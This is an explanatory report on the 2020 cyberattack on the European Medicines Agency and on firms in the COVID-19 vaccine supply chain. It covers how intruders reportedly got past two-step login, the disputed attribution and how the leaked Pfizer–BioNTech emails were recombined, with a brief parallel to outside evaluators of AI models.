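# Attacks on Vaccine Regulators and Supply Chains, and the Parallel with AI Evaluators

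## Who besides the developer handles a new vaccine, and what do they hold?

In late 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's medicines regulator, and accessed confidential documents about the COVID-19 vaccine that the German company BioNTech developed with the American company Pfizer. In January, Oakes (2021) reported in *Documents leaked to the internet in wake of EMA cyberattack* that some of those documents had appeared on the internet. According to the EMA, the hackers had altered some of the emails before publishing them. Around the same time, attackers sent deceptive messages to organisations connected with refrigerated vaccine transport.

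The regulator and the transport firms were indirect targets, meaning that hackers attacked them for what they held about another organisation or could reach there. Mezher (2020), in *EMA hit by cyberattack, Pfizer-BioNTech documents accessed*, quoted BioNTech's assurance that the incident had not breached its own systems or Pfizer's, but the intruders still got BioNTech's documents. Developers of artificial intelligence also rely on independent evaluators and government bodies to test their models, and on suppliers to handle their data. An attacker may find one of these outside organisations easier to break into than the developer.

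The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine was code-named BNT162b2 and later branded Comirnaty. It consists of messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries genetic instructions, inside tiny particles of fat. The EMA explains that a vaccinated person's cells read the instructions and make the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells, and the immune system then treats that protein as foreign. In 2020 the vaccine, or information about it, passed through many organisations that neither company owned.

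### Testing and manufacture

Pfizer wanted early evidence that the blood of vaccinated volunteers could stop the virus. The test for this, a neutralisation assay, uses live coronavirus and so needs a high-containment laboratory. Pfizer did not have one at the time, but the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston did. NHPR's *A Texas Lab Performs Crucial Testing For Pfizer's COVID Vaccine* (2021) describes the method the virologist Pei-Yong Shi developed there. His team mixed laboratory-grown cells with coronavirus that carried a fluorescent tag, then added serum from vaccinated people. The cells stayed healthy if antibodies in the serum blocked the virus, and glowed if the virus infected them.

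Pfizer first contacted Shi on 26 March 2020 and sent him blood samples from its first volunteers, which he kept in a room down the hall from his office. By July the antibody results had encouraged the company to go ahead with its large trial. For some months, Shi's university group held both the samples and the results that Pfizer partly relied on for a major commercial decision, while several rival developers were also asking Shi to work for them.

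The large trial involved a trial contractor, a company that helps developers run clinical studies. ICON, a Dublin firm, worked with 153 sites in the United States, Europe, South Africa and Latin America, which recruited more than 44,000 people in four months. Its staff trained the sites, managed documents, supported the review of consent forms and helped with the trial's supplies. They also checked entries in the trial's database against the original records at the clinic, which is called source data verification. A contractor that does this work sees health information about individual participants and knows how the trial is going at each site. The contractor's role was itself a commercial secret, and ICON could not reveal the details until January 2021, according to The Irish Times' *Irish pharma group Icon carried out trial of Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine*.

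BioNTech and Pfizer did not have enough capacity in their own factories, so they also hired contract manufacturers, which make all or part of a product for the company that developed it. *Covid-19* (2022), by the German drug industry association vfa, lists them by date. Polymun, an Austrian firm, joined in September 2020 to combine the mRNA with the fat particles. Dermapharm, in eastern Germany, did the same work and also filled vials. In October, Rentschler Biopharma (2020) announced that it would handle key steps in making the active substance, the mRNA; vfa describes its task as purification. Developers train such partners thoroughly because whether the vaccine works depends on small details of production. Each manufacturer therefore learns part of the recipe, and it keeps records of its own batches, including any that go wrong.

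### The regulator

The EMA, based in Amsterdam, evaluates medicines for the whole European Union. Its human medicines committee judges whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks and makes a recommendation. The European Commission then makes the legal decision.

A developer seeking approval gives the EMA a regulatory submission, a confidential file of trial and manufacturing data. The EMA's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021) lists the contents of BioNTech's file: administrative information, laboratory and animal studies, clinical results, and complete "quality" data, meaning data on the ingredients, the production process and the checks on each batch. The clinical results soon became public. EMA (2020) announced that 8 of 18,198 vaccinated people in the main trial fell ill with COVID-19, against 162 of 18,325 who had received a dummy injection, a reduction of 95%. Much of the quality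 data stayed secret. A submission combines data that the laboratories, trial contractors and manufacturers each hold only in part.

It also describes the product's faults. The companies made the vaccine for their trials by one process, then switched to a larger-scale one for commercial supply. The first batches from the new process contained a lower proportion of intact mRNA. The companies traced the problem to a shortage of two of RNA's chemical building blocks during production. They added more of both, and the proportion rose nearly to its earlier level. The EMA had meanwhile classed the difference between the trial and commercial material as a "major objection", its term for a serious problem that an applicant has to resolve. It raised other major objections over missing manufacturing certificates and the lack of validation data from the commercial factory. It accepted the companies'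 answers in December, on condition that they send further data on the broken mRNA and on full-scale production.

Anyone can read this history in the assessments that the EMA publishes, though the agency first deletes commercially confidential information. For example, the public text refers to trial participants who received vaccine with "up to a certain level" of truncated mRNA, without giving the percentage. The unedited papers would help a competitor copy the process. They would also help someone who wanted to frighten the public, because they record each problem when the assessors were most worried about it.

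Many people had access to at least some of these papers. The EMA's lead assessors circulated their reports to the full committee, peer reviewers, a working party on biological medicines and a pandemic task force with experts from across Europe. Other regulators also held submissions. BioNTech (2020) stated that by 1 December 2020 the companies had also applied in the United States and the United Kingdom and had begun sending data to Australia, Canada and Japan.

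The EMA worked unusually fast. Normally a developer must submit all its data at the start, but in public health emergencies the EMA uses a "rolling review", in which its committee examines each set of data as it arrives, before the formal application. BioNTech sent laboratory and animal data on 5 October 2020, manufacturing data on 6 November and the formal application on 30 November. The committee recommended approval on 21 December, and the European Commission (2020) granted it the same day. The approval was a conditional marketing authorisation, which allows a medicine that fills an unmet need onto the market with less complete data than usual, provided that its benefits outweigh its risks and the company supplies the missing data by fixed deadlines (EMA, 2020).

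Because the schedule was compressed, assessors were still drafting questions about production in late November, a month before approval. The emails that later leaked date from November.

### Why the vaccine needed storage near minus 70°C

Strands of mRNA break easily. In water, a chemical group on each link of the strand can help split the bond to the next link, as *Considerations for mRNA Product Development, Regulation and Deployment Across the Lifecycle* explains. A broken strand no longer carries the full instructions for the spike protein. Freezing slows this decay, so the vaccine needed special freezers and shipping containers, as Science News reported in *Here's why COVID-19 vaccines like Pfizer's need to be kept so cold*.

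The figure of minus 70°C reflects limited test data as well as chemistry. A manufacturer has to support a shelf life with data, and in 2020 BioNTech and Pfizer had little time to collect it. They gave the EMA up to six months of results for a clinical batch kept at between minus 80 and minus 60°C, and the EMA approved a shelf life of six months at minus 90 to minus 60°C. The mRNA could be kept at about minus 20°C before it went into the fat particles, and the EMA recommended that the companies investigate the same temperature for the finished vaccine. Moderna told NPR that its mRNA vaccine did not need such extreme cold because of the make-up of its fat particles and the company's experience with ten earlier candidates. The limit for Pfizer's vaccine was therefore cautious, but in the winter of 2020 everybody who handled the vaccine had to keep to it. Once thawed, an undiluted vial lasted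 five days in an ordinary refrigerator.

### Suppliers, carriers and customs

A vaccine's cold chain is the refrigerated storage and transport that keeps it usable from factory to patient. Pfizer's cold chain had few warehouses. Its *COVID-19 Vaccine U.S. Distribution Fact Sheet* (2020) describes a "just-in-time" system that sent frozen vials from the factory straight to hospitals, clinics and pharmacies, by air to large hubs and then by road. Governments bought the doses and chose the delivery points, so their health departments knew the order volumes and destinations.

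Softbox, a refrigeration supplier, provided the boxes, according to Packaging World's *Softbox Supports Pfizer in the Global Cold Chain Distribution of COVID-19 Vaccines*. Packed with dry ice, an unopened box stayed cold for up to ten days. Each one carried a temperature logger with GPS, made by Controlant, and a control centre tracked every shipment along its pre-set route day and night. A packaging supplier knows how many boxes its customer has ordered and what they can withstand. A carrier knows when and where it must collect and deliver them, and anyone who can log in to the tracking system can see where they are.

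Customs authorities handled the vaccine at the border. According to Pfizer's (2021) overview of its shipping plans, in countries where the company had no commercial subsidiary, the government took ownership of the vaccine at the port of entry and imported it. Import papers normally state a consignment's contents, quantity, sender and recipient. Each pack of this vaccine held 195 vials of five doses, or 975 doses in total, so anyone who knew the number of packs could work out how much vaccine a country was receiving.

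Some of these firms controlled equipment as well as information. In December 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a checklist for them, *Critical Questions and Considerations for Cold Chain, Storage, and Dry Ice Operations*. It covers stock inventories, chain-of-custody records, the protection of drivers and the location of temporary stores. CISA also asked operators whether computer networks controlled their cooling units and door locks, and how long they could keep vaccines cold if an attacker shut them out of those systems. An intruder who gained control of a cold store's systems could, in principle, spoil vaccine, which would not be possible just by copying a regulator's files.

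### Terms for the attacks

Spear-phishing means sending deceptive messages, written for chosen recipients, to obtain passwords or install malware. Credential harvesting means collecting usernames and passwords for later use, often through a fake login page. The campaign against the cold chain that IBM (2020) disclosed involved both. Two-step verification makes a stolen password less useful because logging in also requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone.

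Attribution is a judgement about who carried out a cyberattack, together with the evidence for it. It can be firm or weak, and the victim, a security company and a government may reach different judgements about the same attack. In a hack-and-leak operation, attackers steal private documents and publish them to influence opinion.

Attackers also targeted the developers in 2020. Mezher reported that by December, cybersecurity authorities around the world had warned of increased attacks on pharmaceutical companies and researchers.

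### Timeline, September 2020 to March 2021

The decisive trial began on 27 July 2020, according to Pfizer's *About Our Landmark Trial*. The review, the attacks and the leak followed within eight months.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2020 | The EMA's pandemic task force agrees to start a rolling review | EMA |
| 6 October | The rolling review begins with laboratory and animal data | EMA |
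| 6 November | BioNTech submits manufacturing data | EMA |
| 18 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce the main efficacy result | Pfizer |
| 30 November | BioNTech submits the formal application | EMA |
| 2 December | The United Kingdom authorises the vaccine for emergency use | Pfizer |
| 3 December | IBM discloses the phishing of the cold chain | IBM |
| 9 December | The EMA discloses that it has suffered a cyberattack | Mezher |
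| 11 December | The United States authorises the vaccine for emergency use | Pfizer |
| 21 December | The EMA recommends the vaccine and the European Commission authorises it | European Commission |
| 12 January 2021 | News that stolen documents have appeared online, after an EMA statement | Oakes |
| Later in January | The EMA states that the perpetrators manipulated some of the leaked emails | EMA |
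| March 2021 | Deadline for the companies to send the EMA further validation data on commercial production | EMA |

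## How was the European Medicines Agency broken into, and by whom?

The EMA has published very little about how the intruders got in, and it has never named them. Most of the detail comes from Dutch and German journalists, who relied on unnamed people close to the investigation. Their reports are fairly consistent with each other, but no investigator has published the technical evidence behind them.

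### What the EMA disclosed

The agency announced the attack on 9 December 2020 in a four-sentence notice, *Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency*. The agency said it had begun a full investigation with law enforcement and would give no details while the investigation was under way. It issued four updates over the next five weeks.

In update 1, the EMA confirmed a data breach. An initial review had found that the attackers accessed "a limited number of documents" belonging to third parties. In update 2, the EMA added that it had hired a specialist company to help investigate and put new security measures in place. Update 3 came on 22 December, according to Reuters' *European medicines regulator says cyberattack limited to one IT application* (2020). In it, the EMA said that the breach was limited to a single IT application and that the attackers had mainly sought data on COVID-19 medicines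 and vaccines. In update 4, on 12 January, the EMA said that some of the documents had appeared online.

The phrase "a limited number" appears in the first two updates and not in the next two. Update 4 was also the first to mention people whose personal data the intruders might have seen. The EMA's later report on 2021 confirmed that the attack had exposed personal data, according to Healthcare IT News' *Europe's medicines watchdog publishes new report identifying COVID-19 lessons learned*.

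The EMA said in every update that the attack had not affected its timetable for evaluating COVID-19 products, and the dates support this. SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack 'Won't Affect Vaccine Delivery Timeline'* reported that when the EMA's head, Emer Cooke, addressed a European Parliament committee on 10 December, the agency was promising a decision on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine by 29 December. The EMA recommended the vaccine eight days before that deadline.

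### What the vaccine companies reported

In its *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020), BioNTech said that the intruders had accessed "some documents relating to the regulatory submission" on an EMA server. It was not aware that any trial participants had been identified through the data. Pfizer said it was unaware of any access to personal data at all (Kemp and Hennop, 2020, *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency*). Both companies made these statements on the day of the announcement, before anyone had finished examining the files. The EMA's later admission about personal data does not show that the intruders saw trial participants' records, because emails between officials and companies also contain personal data.

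On 14 December, Moderna disclosed that the attackers had also accessed "certain documents exchanged in the context of the pre-submission discussions" for its vaccine, Oakes reported. One break-in at the regulator had therefore exposed papers from two competing developers. To get the same material from the companies, an attacker would have had to break into at least two.

None of these statements lists the files. On 19 January 2021, almost six weeks after the announcement, the German government told Green members of parliament in a written reply, *Schutz der Produktion, Verteilung und Abgabe der COVID-19-Impfstoffe*, that it still had no information on which data the attackers had taken and so could not estimate the resulting risk.

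### How the intrusion came to light

*Cyberattacke auf die EMA* (Flade and Tanriverdi, 2020), a report for the German broadcasters WDR and BR on 17 December 2020, gave the fullest early account of the first findings. The EMA noticed the attack early on the morning of 1 December. The hackers had apparently entered through the computer of an employee working from home. They then used the employee's account to open Active Directory, the Microsoft service that controls what each user of the EMA's network may do. This set off an alarm because it happened in the middle of the night.

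The next day the agency questioned the employee and established that someone else was responsible. Further checks indicated that the hackers had already reached large parts of the system and could view a lot of data, including information on both companies' vaccines.

Remote logins were normal by then, so the intruder might have attracted less attention by using the same account during working hours. The EMA had made teleworking compulsory from 16 March to 30 September 2020 and kept its offices only partly occupied for the rest of the year, according to its *Annual activity report 2020* (2021).

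DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020) also attributes the discovery to logins at unusual times. It adds that the hackers had bypassed the agency's two-step verification, though it was unclear how. The article draws on WDR and BR as well as the Dutch broadcaster NOS, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

BioNTech learned of the breach from the EMA on 9 December, eight days after the alarm. Flade and Tanriverdi asked the agency why it had taken so long and received no answer. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also first heard of the incident that day, at 3.46 pm. According to the German government, within 24 hours the BSI alerted German companies that might be affected, so that they could detect and repel similar attacks. The eight-day delay in telling BioNTech was potentially serious because an intruder who can read a regulator's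 correspondence learns which people at a developer deal with the regulator, and could write to them convincingly.

### How the intruders reportedly passed the login

On 6 March 2021 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant published a more detailed account, citing sources close to the investigation, as Reuters (2021) reported. CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, an entry in a collection of cases kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, combines that account with other press reports. It gives the following sequence:

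1. The attackers selected particular EMA employees and sent them emails that appeared to come from colleagues.
2. When recipients fell for the deception, the email installed malware that allowed the attackers to intercept email traffic.
3. In that traffic the attackers noticed a zip file containing a token for a new user. An employee needs such a token to link a mobile app to the agency's login system, after which the app generates the codes for two-step verification.
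4. The attackers took the token and linked their own device, which gave them access to the internal network.
5. They concealed their IP addresses, which would have helped to show where they were connecting from, and logged in unnoticed for more than a month.

Two-step verification works only if the employee's account is linked to the right phone, and the EMA used the token to make that link. If the agency sent tokens by email, anyone who could read the email could register their own phone. The attackers would not have needed to break the code generator or steal a device, because the system would have treated them as a new member of staff setting up an app.

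This would explain the bypass that had puzzled observers in December. It is also consistent with the German government's reply of January 2021, which describes the incident as a data breach through compromised login credentials. That reply is on the record but very general, while the details about the deceptive emails, the malware and the token all come from anonymous sources.

Press reports differ on whose account the attackers used. WDR and BR described an employee working from home, while De Volkskrant's sources described a token meant for a new user. The employee and the new user may have been the same person, or the attackers may have used the new user's token to enter the network and another employee's account once inside.

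In 2020, the year of the attack, the EMA's own auditors found weaknesses in its security. They made nine recommendations on security governance, risk management, IT infrastructure and employees' awareness of security, which they classed as "very important" but not "critical", according to the EMA's annual report. It is unclear whether the audit came before or after the attack, or whether it covered how the agency distributed login tokens. The agency was also recovering from its move from London to Amsterdam, which had included relocating its data centres. According to the report, the move and the pandemic delayed work on some earlier audit recommendations, though the ones still open concerned subjects other than security.

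### How long were they inside?

According to SecurityWeek, Cooke told the European Parliament committee on 10 December that the EMA had been under attack "over the last couple of weeks", which would put the start in late November. De Volkskrant's report that the intruders had access for more than a month implies an earlier start. If they lost access soon after the alarm of 1 December, they must have got in by about the end of October.

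On the longer estimate, the hackers were already inside when BioNTech submitted its manufacturing data on 6 November, and they could have followed the discussion of the broken mRNA from the beginning. On Cooke's estimate, they got in when the assessors were already drafting their questions. The leaked emails date from November, but that doesn't show which estimate is right, because hackers who got in later could still have copied old messages.

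Cooke spoke early in the investigation. According to Flade and Tanriverdi, the EMA received its first report that same day. The longer estimate appeared three months later and may reflect more evidence, although nobody has confirmed the estimate on the record.

### Could the breach have been limited to one application?

The leak seems hard to reconcile with the EMA's statement of 22 December that the breach was limited to one IT application. In update 6, published in January, the EMA said the published material combined data from different users. The material included screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, according to the passage CCDCOE quotes.

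The two statements are compatible if the application was the email system, because a single email system holds the mailboxes of the whole staff. De Volkskrant's account begins with intercepted email, and the EMA's annual report describes the attack as an attempt to access the agency's "documents and correspondence". At least some of the companies' documents could have been email attachments.

However, an ordinary user's login normally opens only that user's mailbox. To see several, the intruders would have needed several people's credentials, a mailbox that colleagues shared, or an administrator's rights. WDR and BR reported that the intruders had access to Active Directory, which controls such rights, so this might have helped them.

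The EMA was referring to a breach of data, whereas the German reporters described how far the hackers had penetrated the network. The intruders could have moved through large parts of it and still have taken documents from only one application.

The December finding may have been incomplete. The investigation was still running, and in the same update the EMA promised to notify any further organisations whose documents were affected. Flade and Tanriverdi reported that the agency apparently did not keep comprehensive records of who had accessed what, which was one reason investigators could not yet tell exactly what the hackers had seen. Without such records, investigators may find no trace of an intruder who did enter a second application.

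In a later presentation, the EMA explained that its own staff, the Dutch police, the hired security company and CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, had used a variety of methods to check the logs that existed. They had to identify every document and then look for trade secrets and personal data in each one, which took a long time. Oakes noted that, as of January 2021, the EMA had not revealed which application it meant. The email system is the most likely candidate, but that is an inference.

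### Two alleged intrusions

De Volkskrant's sources blamed China and Russia for separate break-ins at the EMA. Chinese spies allegedly entered the agency's systems through a German university in the first half of 2020. Russian intruders allegedly broke in later that year, got past the two-step verification and stayed for more than a month, according to Gizmodo's *Chinese and Russian Hackers Reportedly Stole Vaccine Data from European Drug Regulator*.

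Some summaries merge the alleged Russian and Chinese operations. CCDCOE, for example, lists both countries' intelligence agencies as suspects in a single attack of December 2020. This is misleading because the EMA's notices concern one attack, and the method described above belongs to the alleged Russian operation. The alleged Chinese operation is dated to the first half of 2020, but the leak included emails that EMA staff wrote in November. China could be the source of those emails only if its hackers had kept or regained their access.

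The evidence for the Chinese intrusion is particularly thin. The public summaries do not name the university or explain how the attackers got from its systems into the EMA's. The route is plausible because the EMA relies on outside experts, some of whom work at universities. If the story is correct, the university was an indirect target too.

When De Volkskrant published its story, EMA spokesperson Monika Benstetter confirmed only that a criminal investigation was under way and that the agency was cooperating, according to Gizmodo. She did not confirm or dispute that there had been two intrusions.

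*Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator*, The Health Master's copy of the Reuters story, reports that the Russian foreign ministry did not immediately reply to a request for comment and that Moscow had repeatedly denied Western accusations of hacking. Gizmodo says Russian and Chinese officials have historically denied any state role in hacking campaigns. These general denials do not address the details of the EMA case.

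### How strong is the case against a state?

News outlets had reported suspicions of a foreign state before De Volkskrant published its story. In December 2020, a source told NOS that a foreign government had probably been looking for coronavirus research data. WDR and BR reported that the Dutch security authorities presumed the attackers were hackers working for a foreign intelligence service or military. According to Flade and Tanriverdi, the authorities based this on the attackers' methods and malware, and it was unclear which country was involved.

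However, when asked a month later whether the investigation pointed to a state, the German government replied that it had no findings that would allow this conclusion. The reply is surprising because WDR and BR had reported that German security agencies, including the BSI, already had the Dutch results.

The Dutch judgement may have been a working assumption that the German government did not regard as proof. The German government may also have known more than it wished to publish. It put part of its reply in a classified annex to avoid revealing the methods and knowledge of its domestic intelligence service. But that annex supplemented an answer about contacts with the affected companies, and the government did not say it was withholding anything from its answer about a state attacker. That answer shows that in January 2021 a government with an obvious interest in the case was not prepared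 to blame a state, though it does not clear any.

The methods the press described are by themselves weak evidence of who was responsible, because ordinary criminals also send deceptive emails and steal login credentials. Malware can be stronger evidence if it matches code from earlier attacks whose perpetrators are known, but nobody has published a sample of the malware used against the EMA, or even named it. The length of the intrusion and the reported interest in vaccine purchases fit espionage better than extortion.

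Other incidents in 2020 make a Russian operation plausible. In July, security services warned that Russian intelligence was targeting organisations in the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada that were trying to develop a vaccine. In November, Microsoft reported that Russian and North Korean state-backed hackers had tried to steal data from pharmaceutical companies and vaccine researchers, as CCDCOE recounts. These warnings show that Russia wanted such information and had people able to steal it, but so did at least one other country, North Korea.

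The place where the documents appeared also encouraged suspicion of Russia. The security company Cyble saw them in late December on a Russian-speaking forum, where a newly created profile had posted them, according to Paganini (2021), in *EMA*. In an early 2021 memo titled *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, the Dutch health ministry (VWS) noted that media suspicion of Russia rested on where the leak had appeared. The forum is poor evidence of who broke in, because people from many countries use such forums and someone who wanted to implicate Russia could have chosen one deliberately. De Volkskrant later claimed a firmer basis, since its sources were close to the investigation, but those sources did not make their evidence public.

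### What did the intruders want?

According to De Volkskrant's sources, the intruders were less interested in the vaccine than in which countries were buying it and how much. CCDCOE suggests that Russia could have used this information to sell its own vaccines. A seller who knows what a country has already ordered can judge how much more it needs and how urgently. Gizmodo speculates that the data could also have helped a state influence or coerce countries desperate for doses.

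The EMA did not buy the vaccine, so it was not an obvious place to look for this information, but it had some reason to discuss supply because its pandemic duties included coordinating action against medicine shortages. DutchNews.nl reported that NOS's source described different interests, namely the approval procedure and the people involved in vaccine research. An intruder could have wanted all of this, and information about officials and researchers would have been useful for further deceptive emails.

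The thieves could have begun with commercial espionage and decided to leak the documents only after the EMA discovered the intrusion. A spy who wants to keep reading a regulator's mail has good reason to stay quiet, because publishing the documents reveals the theft and leads the victim to change its passwords. But the EMA had already discovered and announced the intrusion by the time the documents appeared in late December, so the thieves had little access left to protect and less to lose by publishing.

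They could also have planned a leak from the start. The EMA found that someone had selected and combined material from different users, so the publisher put effort into the presentation, but this doesn't establish when that person decided to publish.

### Were the thief and the leaker the same?

No public evidence proves that the people who broke in also published the documents. The EMA confirmed that the leaked files were among those the intruders had accessed, so the leak came from this breach. In update 6 it attributed the added titles to "the perpetrators", which implies that the same group stole and published the files. The agency has not said whether it had evidence for this or was using the term loosely.

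Intelligence services can pass stolen files to another department or to an outside propaganda group. Thieves can sell stolen files, and the buyer can post them under a new name. A second intruder could also have found the same weakness in the EMA's login system, although no source has reported this. An account created just before the leak fits all of these possibilities, because it has no history that investigators could trace to an earlier owner.

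The leaked material came from several mailboxes, so the leaker must have had wide access to the EMA's email or been in contact with someone who did. An unconnected member of the public is therefore unlikely to have found it by chance, and it is reasonable to suspect that the intruders supplied the leak. Even if Russian intelligence did carry out the later intrusion, it would take separate evidence to show that it also edited and posted the documents.

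### The investigation since 2021

The Dutch national police's high-tech crime team joined the investigation at the start, according to SecurityWeek. Healthcare IT News reported that CERT-EU and Europol, the EU's police agency, also took part. The EMA met with the affected companies on 7 May to close the incident, but stated in its presentation that "The criminal investigation continues." In its report on 2021, the agency described a "criminal intrusion" that it had contained, but did not name a culprit.

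As of December 2026, no government has publicly attributed the breach to a state, and the Dutch authorities have not announced charges or said that their investigation is over. In July 2020, security services accused Russian intelligence of targeting vaccine developers, so a general reluctance to name Russia does not explain their silence about the EMA. They may lack proof in this case, or they may be protecting the sources and methods that would supply it.

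## What was changed in the leaked Pfizer–BioNTech documents?

According to the EMA's final account, the leaked emails were genuine, but the leakers had picked them from several people's mailboxes, combined them into new images and added titles. The agency did not publish an example, so outsiders know roughly what kinds of changes the leakers made but not which pages they changed.

### Where the files appeared

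Yarix, an Italian security company, traced the leak to two forum posts of 30 December 2020, nine days after the EU approved the vaccine. According to Sanità Digitale's *EMA leaks Yarix trova nel dark web dati riservati sul vaccino Pfizer*, the first post went up at 3.25 pm on a Russian-language forum. About four hours later, a second post, titled "Astonishing fraud! Evil Pfffizer! Fake vaccines!", appeared on another forum. Each author had joined the forum only to post this material. The second post's download link stopped working, and administrators removed the post. The first post also disappeared for a time but came back with new links.

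*The European Medicines Agency's COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks* (Patnaik and Hordijk, 2021) names two forums: Rutor, a Russian dark web marketplace, and RaidForums, an English-language marketplace for stolen databases. It dates the leak to 13 January 2021, but the files must have appeared earlier, because *Alleged docs relating to Covid-19 vaccine leaked in darkweb* (Paganini, 2021) had already described Cyble's discovery of them on 1 January.

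*The EMA covid-19 data leak* (Tinari, 2021), an investigation for the medical journal The BMJ, reported that anonymous accounts had also emailed the files to several journalists, including some at the journal, and to academics around the world. Most attempts to correspond with the senders failed, and none revealed their identity. The senders may have been the forum posters, or people who had downloaded the files and wanted to spread them.

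### How much was leaked

Yarix downloaded a 33.4-megabyte archive of 50 files in five folders. Tinari puts the leak at more than 40 megabytes. According to the VWS memo, the Dutch investigative site Follow the Money counted about 20 documents and 900 pages. Patnaik and Hordijk describe nearly 900 pages, including some 20 email exchanges.

These figures could all describe the same material. Yarix measured a compressed archive, which takes up less space than the files inside it, and a document split into several screenshots counts as several files. But whoever restored the original post also updated it, so later readers may have had a slightly larger set. Yarix could not tell whether the archive contained everything the intruders took, but VWS assumed it was only a part and that more could follow.

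### What the files contained

The files included emails from the EMA's top management, confidential reports by its scientific staff and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech. Cyble also found minutes of meetings, a summary of data on the vaccine's stability and images of the agency's internal web pages. Yarix recognised screenshots of Eudralink, the EMA's system for sending confidential messages securely. Nearly all the material reporters have described dates from the second half of November 2020.

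Much of the correspondence concerned the pressure to approve the vaccine quickly. On 19 November the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said publicly that the EMA could approve the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines by the end of the year. The next day an EMA official wrote that there were "still issues with both". Another email described a call with a European commissioner as rather tense and at times unpleasant. NL Times' *EMA pressured to approve first Covid vaccine quickly* (2021), a summary of Follow the Money's report, attributes to Noël Wathion, the EMA's deputy director, a 19 November email warning of "political fallout" if the EU approved the vaccine much later than the United Kingdom and the United States. On 22 November an official told Commission staff that the agency was speeding up everything it could but had to keep the scientific review as robust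 as possible.

The Commission and the EMA both denied that politics had influenced the assessment. Follow the Money could not tell from the files whether the pressure had affected how long the review took. The EU approved the vaccine 19 days after Britain authorised it and ten days after the United States did, so the Commission did not get the simultaneous approval it reportedly wanted.

The other main subject was the quality of the first commercial batches. Patnaik and Hordijk belonged to an international team of reporters that published its first story on the files in Business Insider Germany on 15 January. Le Monde reported on the contents the next day.

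### The EMA's two statements

When that team first asked about the files, an EMA spokesperson said the agency "would not verify" their authenticity because hackers had stolen them. In update 5, published later on 15 January, the EMA confirmed that the leak included internal emails about the evaluation of COVID-19 vaccines and said that some of the correspondence "has been manipulated by the perpetrators prior to publication".

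The update did not explain what "manipulated" meant. SecurityWeek's *EU Regulator* quotes a further comment from the EMA that some of the correspondence had not appeared in its original form or had appeared with "comments or additions by the perpetrators". The EMA did not say whether the additions were notes beside the emails or false sentences inside them.

Ten days later, in update 6, the EMA gave more detail. It said that "individual emails are authentic", but that the perpetrators had selected and aggregated data from different users, made screenshots from multiple folders and mailboxes, and added titles. Some documents had not appeared in their complete, original form, and the agency said they might have been taken out of context.

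The second statement greatly narrows the first. The 15 January statement could reasonably lead a reader to suspect that the hackers had rewritten officials' emails, but on 25 January the EMA objected to how the material had been selected, arranged and labelled. The agency had acknowledged to the reporters Patnaik and Hordijk that the leaked emails reflected discussions that had taken place.

The EMA vouched for the emails but did not mention the reports and presentations, although nobody has produced evidence that these were false. A document that is not "integral" could be missing an attachment, a reply or a paragraph. The "additional titles" could be the names of the forum posts, the names of the files or headings placed on the images. The difference matters because readers could mistake a sober heading above a screenshot of official emails for the agency's own, whereas nobody would think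 that the EMA had written "Evil Pfffizer".

### Why this differs from forging an email

A composite screenshot can mislead even if every word in it is genuine. Suppose one official writes that the Commission wants a quick decision, and another later writes that the commercial batches are worse than the trial batches. The leak contained emails of roughly this kind, from 19 and 23 November. An image that placed one directly above the other would suggest that the EMA had responded to a quality problem by hurrying, though neither official wrote that. There is no public evidence that the leakers made this particular image.

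If the EMA's second statement is right, a journalist can safely quote a sentence from one of the emails, but cannot assume that the messages on a page belonged together, that nobody replied to them, or that the heading is original.

The agency could expose a forged email by showing the original, but to correct a misleading selection of emails it would have to publish the rest of the correspondence, which contains the companies' trade secrets.

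### How "manipulated" became "doctored"

News reports and reference works have often described the changes more strongly than the EMA's second statement supports. DW's *Hackers 'manipulated' stolen COVID vaccine papers* (2021) reported on 16 January that the hackers had "altered" the documents, a fair paraphrase of the only statement then available. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Cybercriminals manipulated COVID-19 vaccine files before sharing them* went further, saying that criminals had "altered the data".

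Some writers described the leaked material as altered even while quoting the EMA's later statement, in which the agency called the emails authentic. Tinari wrote that, according to the EMA, the leaked information was "partially doctored". CCDCOE's entry has "data modification" in its title and refers throughout to "altered documents".

The EMA is partly responsible for this, since it chose the word "manipulated" and did not withdraw it. Most readers will take "doctored" to mean that somebody changed the text or the figures, although the word is not strictly wrong, since a composite screenshot is in a sense a new document. They may then dismiss the laboratory results in the emails as invented, and nothing in the EMA's statements supports that conclusion.

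The vague wording also suited the Commission. Patnaik and Hordijk report that it hastily called a press briefing on 15 January, an hour after it answered their team's questions about political pressure. Its spokesperson, Stefan De Keersmaecker, said there that some of the documents seemed to have been manipulated and that people should treat them with the utmost care. The warning was justified, but it did not establish whether the emails about pressure were genuine.

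### The request for evidence

According to VWS, the site Follow the Money complained on 22 January, three days before the second statement, that the EMA's press office had been reticent and inconsistent when journalists asked how the leakers had manipulated the documents. The EMA had refused to provide any evidence of manipulation, citing the police investigation.

The reason is plausible, because the originals were evidence in a criminal case and the differences between them and the published versions might have helped the police identify the leaker. But the agency could have listed the composite images without releasing any originals. Update 6 addressed part of the complaint by describing the kinds of change, but it still did not identify any altered pages.

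The EMA's claim therefore rests on the agency's own word. It is credible because the agency held the originals and because its second statement confirmed, against its own interest, that embarrassing emails were real. But even after that statement, the Dutch ministry's analyst remained cautious and wrote about what the leakers' motives would be if manipulation had occurred.

### One email about broken mRNA

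The effect of reading a single genuine email is clearest for mRNA integrity, the proportion of the vaccine's mRNA that is intact. On 23 November 2020, a senior EMA official listed several problems with the vaccine. Tinari reports that one was "a significant difference" between the batches used in trials and those proposed for sale. Integrity had fallen from around 78% to 55%. The official wrote that the cause was unknown and that the consequences for safety and efficacy were "yet to be defined".

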